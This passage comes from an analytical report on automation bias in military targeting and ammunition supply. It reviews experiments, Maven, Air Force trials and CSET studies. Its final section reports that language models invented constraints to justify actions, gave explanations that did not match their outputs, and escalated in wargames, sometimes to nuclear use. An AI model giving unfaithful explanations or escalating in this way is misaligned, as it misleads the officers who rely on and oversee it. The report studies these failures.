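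The civilians had even more reason to defer, since their practice scores were barely better than guessing. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Most of the civilians were also not American, and they took part three years earlier, before ChatGPT came out. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but they accept that it partly explains the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. West Point also selects its students, so its training may not explain the result.

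The task is the larger limitation in applying the results to fires officers. In the easier rounds, participants could see evidence on the screen that the AI was wrong, but an officer who reads that a certain battery should engage a certain launcher has no picture showing whether this is the best use of the battery. The design also could not capture errors of omission, because participants received advice every time they had a chance to revise an answer.

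### Knowing a little about AI

The civilian data came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index of AI background.

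People with the least background, as measured by this index, were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

A short introductory course could therefore do harm by moving officers from unwarranted suspicion to unwarranted trust. The study does not show that this happens, because it compared different people at one moment instead of following the same people as they learned. The results for high scorers are also uncertain. According to Kahn and colleagues, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly, so a high score mostly reflected familiarity and experience.

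The West Point comparison does not settle the matter. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in that data, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding. But the statistical model was built to detect a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve that rises and then flattens or falls. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and followed wrong advice less often, as such a curve would predict, but the groups differed in too many other ways for this to confirm it.

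### Recommending a pairing or showing the facts

An experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, published in 2007, resembles the fires officer's job much more closely. Participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery units and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007), by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, describes the design and results.

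The researchers compared four kinds of aid. The first listed possible pairings of friendly and enemy units with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The second put all the pairings in order of priority, the third showed the top three, and the fourth showed only the top one. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

When the aid was right, all four versions made decisions more accurate. Recommendations helped more than facts did, and recommending the single best pairing helped most. Correct recommendations also made decisions much faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list of facts.

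The full ranked list also misled people, even though it included every option, with the right pairing lower down. Adding alternatives to a screen may therefore do little to protect an officer if the software also marks one as best. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that software should automate decisions only to a "moderate level", with room for the operator's input. This is hard to reconcile with their own evidence, because even the mildest recommendation had the same kind of drawback.

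Two other experiments found a similar pattern. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify and engage aircraft in an air-defence task. Some received status information about a target, and others received a recommendation about its identity. The aid's errors harmed performance more among those who received recommendations. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Pilots who had the aid did better than those without it when its advice was accurate, but worse when its advice was wrong.

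Parasuraman and colleagues' explanation depends on who judges how much facts such as distances and stocks matter in choosing a pairing. People who see only the facts have to make that judgement themselves, and in doing so they examine the evidence that could expose a mistake. A recommendation already includes that judgement and can hide the underlying data, and people may stop looking for options that the software did not propose.

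In the earlier example with two units and two targets, one screen might show that unit 1 has a 0.7 chance of success against A and 0.5 against B. Another might show only "unit 1 to B". To use the first screen, an officer has to consider how much B matters. The officer can approve the assignment on the second screen without doing so, even if they know that B no longer matters tonight.

This remedy has limits. With hundreds of units and targets, nobody can work out a good allocation from a table of facts, which is why the software is needed. Displaying facts also doesn't help when they are wrong, as with an outdated stock figure.

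Whether recommendations improve decisions overall depends partly on how often they are right. In an invented example, people choose correctly 85 per cent of the time from a display of facts alone. With a recommendation, they choose correctly 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, people with recommendations make 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 per cent of decisions correctly, slightly better than with the facts alone. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, the result is 77 per cent. The two displays produce equal results when the software is right about 78 per cent of the time.

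Near that point, the kind of error matters more than the number. In 1,000 decisions with the 80 per cent software, people make 140 errors with the recommendation display and 150 with the display of facts. But 100 of the 140 occur where the software was wrong. If the software fails systematically, for instance by mistaking one type of civilian lorry for a launcher, those 100 errors will repeatedly involve the same kind of target.

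### Rare errors and misplaced trust

Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice harmed decisions more when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues call it a paradox that people rely more on better software and are less prepared when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

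More accurate software can still reduce bad decisions, even if people follow its wrong advice more often. An aid whose accuracy improves from 60 to 80 per cent makes half as many errors, so people would have to follow wrong advice more than twice as often for the total number of bad decisions to rise. The danger comes when conditions change, as they did for the image-recognition model trained on summer pictures. People may then keep the trust they formed in good conditions when they most need to check the advice.

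These findings may be compatible with the West Point result, in which cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested but still followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. The older studies looked at what people do after using a more or less reliable aid, while the cadets read a one-sentence description of one. An officer will usually have both a description of the aid and experience using it, and none of these experiments tested which one people believe when the description is reassuring but the aid has performed poorly.

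### The Tomahawk experiment

In another experiment, errors arose from information that was unavailable to the software. The US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and a single strike might involve 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert from its planned target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile.

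Sixty-four engineering students received about 90 minutes of training and a printed table of missiles and targets. The table showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time was left to redirect each one. Each student solved one problem with a recommendation and one without. The recommendation used shaded circles to rank three missiles, with a black circle for the best fit. For half the students, the recommendation was wrong because the algorithm could not take extra intelligence into account.

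Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations but were no more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They also took no longer to decide when it was wrong, so the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence apparently did not make them pause.

The evidence for automation bias is only suggestive, as Cummings and Guerlain accept. Each student made just one decision with the aid. Students given a wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of information to consider, which may have made their problem harder whatever the ranking showed.

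This kind of error is still realistic. Cummings and Guerlain give the example of an intelligence agency that expects another target to appear soon. The operator might then want to save the best missile for that target, although the algorithm would use the missile now. Commanders and intelligence staff often know things like this that nobody has entered in the system.

Because of this result, the computer in the next prototype would not rank missiles. It would still eliminate those that could not do the job, such as those with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, because this meant applying fixed rules to a long list. Cummings and Guerlain planned to return to recommendations once they knew more about how operators made these decisions.

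This division of work also suits ground fires. Software can exclude batteries that are out of range or have the wrong ammunition without deciding which target matters most. The officer then chooses from a short list. Choosing without a ranking is slower, since the ranking did help students decide faster, and a slow decision can be wrong if mobile launchers have moved by the time it is made.

### Ninety seconds to replan

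People use software more when they are short of time. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to match missiles on ships to planned missions, which outnumbered the missiles. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan covered the most important missions, used missiles with a high chance of hitting, and drew on ships due back in port soon.

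Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the software for one. Its plans always met the fixed requirements but were usually not the best available, and the researchers told participants so during training. Everyone had five minutes. In one of the two scenarios, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' order of importance, leaving participants 90 seconds to replan.

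The change of orders doubled the odds of greater use of the software (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans did not differ significantly. The pressure may have been too mild to affect quality, or the software may have made up for it. With only 16 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference.

Individual behaviour varied more than the averages suggest. Some participants refused to use the software because they did not know how it worked and had heard that its plans were not the best possible. They seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed, because the careful plans they had been building by hand were now wrong. Others said afterwards that they should have asked the software for a new plan but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best result under time pressure considered the software's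 plan good enough, accepted it after the new orders, and then changed two missile assignments.

One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer used to planning flights with a computer, trusted the software and considered its plan good enough. One officer's response is weak evidence, but it does not fit the idea that experienced people are always more sceptical.

The software's plans never broke the fixed requirements, so the experiment measured how often people used the software, not how often it misled them. Using it more may well have been the right response to a shorter deadline. Horowitz and Kahn treat the link between time pressure and automation bias as settled by research in other fields and did not test it separately. In the West Point experiment, the difficulty level combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the published results do not isolate the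 effect of time. Research on targeting still lacks an experiment that varies both the deadline and whether the recommended pairing is correct.

### What service members say about trusting AI

Surveys have reached more senior people than the experiments have, but they measure opinions. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. He found that the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

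In an article for Brookings, Lushenko describes a survey experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI to see which affected service members' willingness to work with it. A blog post by Higher Education Whisperer (2024), based on a conversation with him, reports that US personnel were most comfortable with non-lethal AI and trusted lethal AI more if it protected their own troops. This evidence is thin, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, staffs will be most willing to trust a recommendation when an enemy battery is already firing at their own side, which is also when they have the least time to check it.

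Younger personnel also have reservations about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) questioned the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in war. Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing trust in principle combined with conservative views about how the military should use and oversee AI. The cadets in their own study had similarly mixed views. They were more likely than the civilians to see many beneficial uses for AI, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

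Stated trust in AI is a poor guide to what people do with its recommendations. The cadets and civilians had almost the same average trust in AI, yet the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Trust scores did not predict who followed it, either. An armed force can learn something about morale and acceptance by surveying its officers, but even if they report healthy scepticism, it will not know whether they would notice a wrong pairing of unit and threat.

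Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Few studies have tested serving fires officers under real workloads with a commander waiting for an answer.

### What training might change

None of these experiments compared people trained to deal with faulty recommendations with people who were not, so the case for training rests on indirect evidence. The cadets' results are encouraging, but West Point's AI teaching is only one of many things that set them apart. Participants in the missile-planning experiment did better early in whichever scenario came second, so practice with the software probably helps people plan, but this does not show that it helps them catch the software's mistakes. In the Tomahawk experiment, every student had passed a test on reading the display, yet students still gave more wrong answers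 when the recommendation was wrong.

The content of the training probably matters more than the amount. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people evaluate the output critically and check it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially with people who know little about AI. A one-line explanation of why the software recommended a particular battery could therefore increase users' trust without improving their judgement.

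Practice with planted errors is a more promising approach. An instructor could insert wrong pairings into a training exercise, some due to outdated stock figures and others to a change in the commander's priorities, and record which ones the officers caught. The exercise would also need correct recommendations that look odd, since officers who learn only to be suspicious will reject good advice. The instructor could then score how often officers accepted bad advice and how often they rejected good advice, which the published West Point figures do not allow.

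Training individuals will not help if their orders contradict the training. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military may instruct staff, through its standard procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure and approves a bad recommendation may show no personal bias, in which case the mistake lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

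## Exercises, technical trials and a study of ammunition supply

Military exercises resemble a working headquarters more closely than laboratory experiments do, because serving personnel work with software they might use in war. They are also less controlled, since the armed forces run them partly to develop the software. The published results are mostly about speed and staff numbers, and much less about wrong recommendations.

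### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known result comes from CSET, which reported in 2024 that a cell of about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Time-critical targets are those that might soon move or disappear.

The corps developed this way of working in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. General John Cogbill, quoted by MeriTalk (2024), said the series began in 2020 as a fires exercise in which AI searched surveillance data for possible targets and the staff passed them digitally to a unit that could shoot. Soldiers practise the whole targeting chain, including identifying targets they may lawfully attack and assigning them to firing units. They start with simple simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets. According to the US Department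 of War (the Defense Department), the December 2025 exercise also tested drones and defences against them, and used Maven to share the targeting data.

CSET's researchers interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The comparison therefore relies largely on accounts from people who built or used the system. CSET provides no records from either cell and does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the time from detection to strike, or something else.

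The two head counts may also cover different kinds of work. The 20 people worked in the corps's cell, while the 2,000 may include staff who supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere. The corps also had outside help from at least 21 companies, which took part in developing Maven for the exercises.

CSET's 2026 study repeats the claim in a stronger form, saying that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. But matching a wartime cell's performance in an exercise is not the same as doing its work in war, when the enemy hides and people live near the targets.

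The comparison does not count wrong recommendations, such as mislabelled objects, badly chosen firing units, or targets that the staff approved but should have refused. It also does not count civilian harm. No civilians live on a practice range, so an exercise could at most record whether the staff would have approved a strike that endangered them.

General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. This gave the developers a clear goal and the freedom to change direction, but a more efficient cell may make more errors or fewer. Fewer handovers mean fewer copying mistakes but also, as with Maven's single screen, fewer chances to question a target. The published comparison does not show which effect was larger.

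Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. The figure, which appears in the headline of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, is a goal and not a measured rate. If all 20 people spent the whole hour making decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. An analyst can recognise a tank in that time but can hardly find out who now uses a building. CSET warns in its 2026 study that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time such judgements need. A staff cut to 20 would also have few people to fall back on if the software failed.

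Maven can also help choose the firing unit. It exchanges data with the Army's fire support software, so it can collect information about firing units and, once a person approves, send them a target and an order to fire. CSET says an AI decision support system can suggest to a corps fires officer which units are best able to engage a threat, but CSET gives no figure for how often the suggested unit was the right one.

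### How accurately Maven recognises objects

The public figures on Maven's detection accuracy are old. The earliest come from its first trial, in December 2017, when computers identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone. The computers were right about 60 per cent of the time after a few days and about 80 per cent after just over a week and several software updates, according to a Defense One article that UAS Vision reposted.

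The most quoted accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on Maven, the subject of *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. They are about 60 per cent for Maven, falling below 30 per cent in poor conditions, and 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures do not necessarily mean that the models had become worse since 2017, because an accuracy figure applies only to a particular kind of image, object and weather. CSET's 2024 paper mentions soldiers who noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In combat, a staff would have to notice such a drop before acting on the wrong labels.

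The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the Maven programme, makes a more favourable claim. Its undated page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, says Maven has improved its models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. The agency does not say for which objects or in what conditions. The figures of 60 and 84 per cent describe models and analysts from at least two years ago, and the page gives no newer ones.

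A fires officer cannot judge how far to trust a label from the detection rate alone, because that rate leaves out false alarms. Suppose an area contains 100 rocket launchers and 9,900 other vehicles. A model with a 60 per cent detection rate correctly labels 60 of the launchers. If it also mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, it adds 99 false labels, and only 38 per cent of its labels are right. Raising the detection rate to 84 per cent increases that share to 46 per cent. Halving the false alarms instead increases it to 55 per cent. The officer needs to know both rates, and also how accurate analysts are when they work with the model's labels, because that is how the corps uses the labels.

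### The Air Force's trials of weapon recommendations

The US Air Force has published more about the quality of recommendations. In 2025 it held three two-week trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, worked through a simulated battle without help while software developers watched. The developers then wrote tools for one part of the job, and the battle managers tried them.

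Most of the figures come from officers involved in the trials, as reported in the Air Force's own press articles. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the April trial. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) covers the July trial, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the September trial.

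| | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | Build complete courses of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | People with software took a seventh of the time | Software took about 8 seconds, people about 16 minutes | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes |
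| Quality | Software made errors about as often as people | Software made errors about as often as people; one tool's options were about 70% valid | 97% of plans from the best software were workable, against 48% of people's |

The speeds in the table measure different things. The seven-fold gain in April was for the whole decision, made by a person using software. The later figures cover only the time the software took to produce its options. If an officer spends five minutes checking a recommendation that took eight seconds to produce, the whole decision takes just over five minutes.

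The April design may also have exaggerated the gain. Participants first faced a battle without the software and then a "similar but not identical" one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. To separate the two effects, half the participants would have had to use the software first. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, but it also responded to more than twice as many problems, so it found less than one and a half times as many per problem.

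The July trial came closest to addressing the fires officer's question of what should engage a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the software ranked the available weapon systems for each target, often with reasons. The options included aircraft, Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities.

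Officials gave very different figures for this trial. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team in charge, said that the software made recommendations sixteen times faster than people and produced thirty times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, gave the times in the table in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, which differ by a factor of 120. He also said that the software generated ten options while people generated three. Another participant remembered the task taking about 10 minutes without the software. The officials may have been describing different tools or parts of the trial, but the published accounts do not explain the differences.

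The number of options is a poor measure of their value. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager with an hour to review one tool's solutions would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, people will look at the top few, so the trial results would need to include how often the highest-ranked option was valid. The published validity rate of 70 per cent covers all of one tool's recommendations. According to Ohlund, one correction to its algorithm would have raised the rate to more than 90 per cent, but the team had not made that correction before the test.

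Software with an error rate similar to a person's can still make many more errors, because it produces more options. If both are wrong 20 per cent of the time, three options from a person contain 0.6 errors on average and 300 from software contain 60. The software may also make different kinds of errors. Claude said that not all of its options were viable and gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather. A battle manager who knows the weapon and the forecast would reject that option at once, but other errors would be harder to spot. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he was not trained to make full use of other services' systems. The software can suggest a destroyer that he would never have thought of, but he may not be able to tell whether the suggestion is sound.

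The September result compares a figure of 97 per cent for the best software in the trial with one of 48 per cent for people's plans in general. This weakens what looks like the strongest evidence that software can plan better than people. A fair comparison would be between the average tool and the average crew, or between the best of each. Henley also does not report how many plans the judges assessed, who the judges were, or whether they knew which plans came from software.

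The tasks also suited computers. A course of action had to account for fuel, timing, routes, risk and the combination of forces, and software does not make arithmetic slips when adding up fuel. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in July. Instead, the organisers told participants about events such as an airfield closure. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, during the trial. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

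However, trained crews produced workable plans less than half the time, so refusing to use software would also have drawbacks. It is not yet known how crews and software perform together when the software is wrong. The published accounts do not show how often battle managers accepted an unworkable recommendation or rejected a workable one. Nguyen said her trust grew as she used the tools, but researchers would have to compare her trust with her decisions to show whether it was justified.

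### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks. In the simulations, one company's tool recommended what to do about a target, another's ranked the forces that could do it, and a third added the support they would need. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's estimate, but it is close to the seven-fold gain of April 2025. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. The published accounts do not report what share of the plans were workable.

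That share would be useful here because errors can build up when one tool feeds another. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73 per cent of cases. At 97 per cent each, the figure is 91 per cent. The real result could be better, since a later tool may expose a bad idea by finding no way to carry it out, or worse, if a tool handles flawed input badly. The 2025 scores are for separate tasks, so they cannot show which is the case.

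Another round followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading a mixed crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the simulation and that participants could see measurements of their performance as they worked, but the article does not publish them. Changing the rules was a good addition because it tests whether the software and its users detect that a previously permitted strike is now forbidden.

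### How ammunition reaches the batteries

The battery best suited to a target can be out of ammunition. CSET's 2026 study examines how the Army supplies ammunition to its artillery and rocket units, and where software could advise the logistics officer. The study analyzes a staff process and does not include a trial. It cannot report the accuracy or speed of the system it proposes because the complete system does not exist, although developers may be working on some parts.

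The staff first forecasts what each unit will need, based on the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. Next it collects reports of what the units have and what they have fired. It then checks those reports, finds out what is available along the supply chain, and writes an order. Finally, it plans the delivery by finding trucks, crews and usable roads, and by coordinating with commanders whose areas the convoys will cross. Staffs do much of this by voice, email and chat.

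Maven already holds the targets that the staff has developed or is still developing, so software could forecast how many rounds they will require. The logistics officer would then learn of the need before a unit requested more ammunition. But the forecast would cover only the targets the staff knows about. For example, a battery that expects to fire at four known bridges may use most of its ammunition on launchers that appear overnight.

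**Stock reports.** Units send logistics status reports (LOGSTATs), which give the stock on hand, the rate of use and the expected need over the next 24 to 72 hours. CSET says these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Army Sustainment (2016), a professional magazine, found that the main cause of inaccurate reports was the lack of standard measures. When observers asked units what they meant by a "day of supply", the units usually gave a vague answer or a rough assumption. A battery with 240 shells has two days of supply if it expects to fire 120 a day, but half a day if it expects to fire 480, so two units could each report two days of supply while holding very different stocks.

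Different communications systems may require different report formats, which adds to the confusion. Observers at the training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, saw units struggle to forecast their needs and rarely do more than react to shortages, according to the U.S. Army's *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight*. The Company Leader's *CAVLOG* (2019) describes a cavalry squadron in which inconsistent reports and poor systems led to wrong forecasts and then inadequate resupply. These accounts show how the error arises, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

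The Army Software Factory, a military software unit, is working on LOG TAK, a tool that would let units report digitally. CSET proposes putting these reports into Maven, where staffs could compare them with current and future fire plans. The system could then identify which units were most likely to run short and recommend to the logistics officer how to resupply them. Barron (2025), in *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, quotes an Army manual that calls numbers without analysis "useless" to a commander, who also needs a recommendation. But a clear recommendation from software can make a poor report look more reliable than it is.

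With stock figures from both the firing units and the depots, Maven could continuously update a draft ammunition order. The responsible commander would review it and decide when to send it. When ammunition is short, the draft would also have to propose which units go without. That proposal involves a judgment about which part of the battle matters most, so the logistics officer needs to see whose priorities it reflects.

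For delivery, CSET suggests adding a live map of usable and threatened roads, and planning tools like those FedEx, UPS and Amazon use. Army engineers are already developing route-finding tools. CSET expects the system to produce a full delivery plan in minutes. Staffs could use the time saved to respond faster, or to review the plan and consider alternatives. CSET also expects fewer mistakes from retyping data and using outdated copies, and hopes for gains on the scale of "20 doing the work of 2,000".

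This last hope depends on the corps's comparison, with all the gaps described above. The commercial example is better evidence that computers can solve large delivery problems. But parcel companies have current data on their warehouses, vehicles and drivers, and they know from customers' orders what to deliver. An army must guess what its batteries will need while an enemy tries to destroy its trucks. CSET acknowledges that UPS does not deliver off-road or under attack. The Army could test the claim by having two staffs, one with the software and one without, supply the same simulated force. It could then count how often batteries ran out of ammunition and how many deliveries went to units that did not need them.

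### What tonight's delivery does to tomorrow's targets

A supply recommendation affects targeting because it helps determine which units can fire later. Suppose a northern and a southern battery are low on rockets, and a single convoy can reach only one of them before dawn. The fire plan lists eight targets in the north and three in the south. The software recommends supplying the northern battery, and the logistics officer agrees.

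At five in the morning, a radar finds several enemy launchers in the south. The southern battery is closer but has enough rockets for only one engagement. The fires officer's software correctly leaves that battery out of the plan for the other launchers and proposes aircraft, which will take longer to arrive. The data was correct and the forecast may have been reasonable, but the logistics officer's decision the evening before has narrowed the fires officer's choices, perhaps without the two discussing it.

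If the forecast had relied on a bad target list, the error would have affected supply too. Suppose staff had failed to remove six of the northern targets after the plan changed. The convoy would then have carried rockets to the wrong battery. Staff could correct the list in a minute at dawn, but moving the rockets might take a day. Supply can also reinforce earlier choices. A battery with plenty of ammunition gets more fire missions and uses more rounds, so it receives more when forecasts are based on past use. A neighbouring battery that fires little because it is short of ammunition may appear not to need any.

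A good supply plan therefore keeps some ammunition for targets that nobody has found yet. In *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026), Andy Markoff, a former US Marine who fought near Mosul in 2016, describes making this calculation in his head. He had to judge whether each target was worth one of the few available weapons, or whether to hold that weapon in case a more important target appeared. Markoff now runs Smack Technologies, which offers software to help commanders decide which targets to strike and in what order. His account shows that the problem is real, but not that the software solves it.

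### How a stock error reaches the fires officer

Suppose the southern battery reports 24 rockets at six in the morning and fires 18 by noon. A radio failure stops its next report, so the shared record still shows 24. In the afternoon, the supply software classifies the battery as well stocked and recommends sending the convoy elsewhere. The logistics officer checks the record, sees 24 and approves the recommendation.

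That evening, the fires software uses the same record to recommend the southern battery for a target that requires 12 rockets. The fires officer checks the stock figure, sees 24 and also approves. The battery has only six rockets, so it has to refuse the mission. No resupply is on the way, because the convoy was redirected on the basis of the same false figure. Both officers checked the record that the software had used, just as the earlier reviewers relied on the same source as the machine. The earlier example of a unit without ammunition showed how much such an error can worsen the overall allocation.

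This error becomes visible when the battery refuses, but the opposite error may never be noticed. If the record shows no rockets when the battery has 24, the software leaves the battery off the list, so nobody asks it to fire and it has no reason to point out the mistake. The fires officer chooses from the remaining units and may use a slower aircraft or a less precise weapon. If this increases the danger to civilians, an investigator might examine the choice of weapon without learning that a better one was available.

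A correct total can also mislead. CSET gives the example of a ship reporting that half of its missile launch cells have stopped working. Planners must know which missiles are in the working cells to know what the ship can fire. For a rocket battery, the staff also needs to know the type of rocket, the condition of the launchers and whether the crew is available.

Connecting the systems would help with some of these errors. If Maven sends a battery orders to fire 18 rockets, it can subtract 18 from the last reported stock and flag a record that still shows 24. It would also need data on missions ordered by radio and rockets that failed to launch, but even an imperfect comparison would show the staff when to call the battery. A shared record also avoids outdated copies. CSET mentions an air planner who might use an old target list after someone has moved one of its targets to the no-strike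 list, which could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

One wrong entry in a shared record reaches everyone who uses it. CSET warns that officers may check less if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". The people who collect the data often know its faults, and CSET reports that some are reluctant to share it because others may misunderstand its limitations. For example, a fires officer at headquarters may see a figure without knowing, as the battery's supply sergeant does, that it was estimated before the last mission.

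The software should therefore show when each stock figure was last confirmed, who confirmed it, and how many rounds the unit has been ordered to fire since. For a scarce weapon or a target near civilians, the fires officer could also ask the battery directly before choosing a unit. The logistics officer has to report any doubts about the stock figures along with the figures themselves. An officer who knows that a battery has not reported since morning, and doesn't say so, contributes to any resulting error even though someone else approves the strike.

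## Tests of language models as military advisers

A solver or classifier gives an officer an allocation, a score or a label. A language model can also explain an allocation in prose, draw on written reports and answer follow-up questions. Researchers have often tested language models on whether to escalate a crisis, less often on which targets to strike, and hardly at all on which battery should fire or which needs ammunition.

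### From written orders to proposed plans

Much of what a staff knows exists only as text in orders, intelligence reports and chat messages. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model at the start of planning to extract a unit's tasks and objectives from its written orders. A model can answer questions and draft courses of action, as in Maven. It can also summarise a night's reports or sort a target list by criteria an officer types in.

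Developers can also connect the model to other software so that it works as an agent, carrying out several steps towards a goal. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), an agent that lacked enough data to recommend a target, or one asset over another, could direct another sensor to collect more.

This flexibility helps when the important fact is in a document. If a report mentions that the division will no longer use a certain road tonight, a language model could move the launcher covering that road down the list without waiting for someone to update the launcher's target value. But the model could also misread the report, and the officer would see a reordered list with no changed value to question.

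### Why the errors look different

When a solver has a wrong stock figure, an officer can trace the bad plan back to that figure. A language model's errors can be harder to trace because it generates its answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text so far. If a battery reports six rockets and a mission needs 12, a model summarising 20 such reports might still write that the battery has enough, and the sentence would read just like a true one. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that some models invented rules or constraints when they had to justify an action.

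A language model can also produce different answers to the same question, because its word choice is usually partly random. Rewording the question can change the recommendation even when the facts stay the same.

The reasons a language model gives for an answer are also generated text and may not reflect how it reached that answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, cites 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues showing that explanations can omit the cues that influenced an answer. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, a language model assigns interceptors to incoming targets, and in one sample reply its explanation does not match its assignments. According to the explanation, interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one, so an officer who read only the explanation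 would be wrong about both interceptors. The paper offers this reply only as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often such mismatches occur.

### Models in simulated crises

Goecks and Waytowich's COA-GPT was one of three projects from 2024 that shaped later research. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *WARBENCH* that it used GPT-4 Turbo to generate courses of action quickly. They warn that scoring plans only on enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating old mistakes of attrition warfare.

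The other two projects concerned escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries, in which most models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, but the comparison with experts is still useful because the newer tests described below did not test people on the same scenarios.

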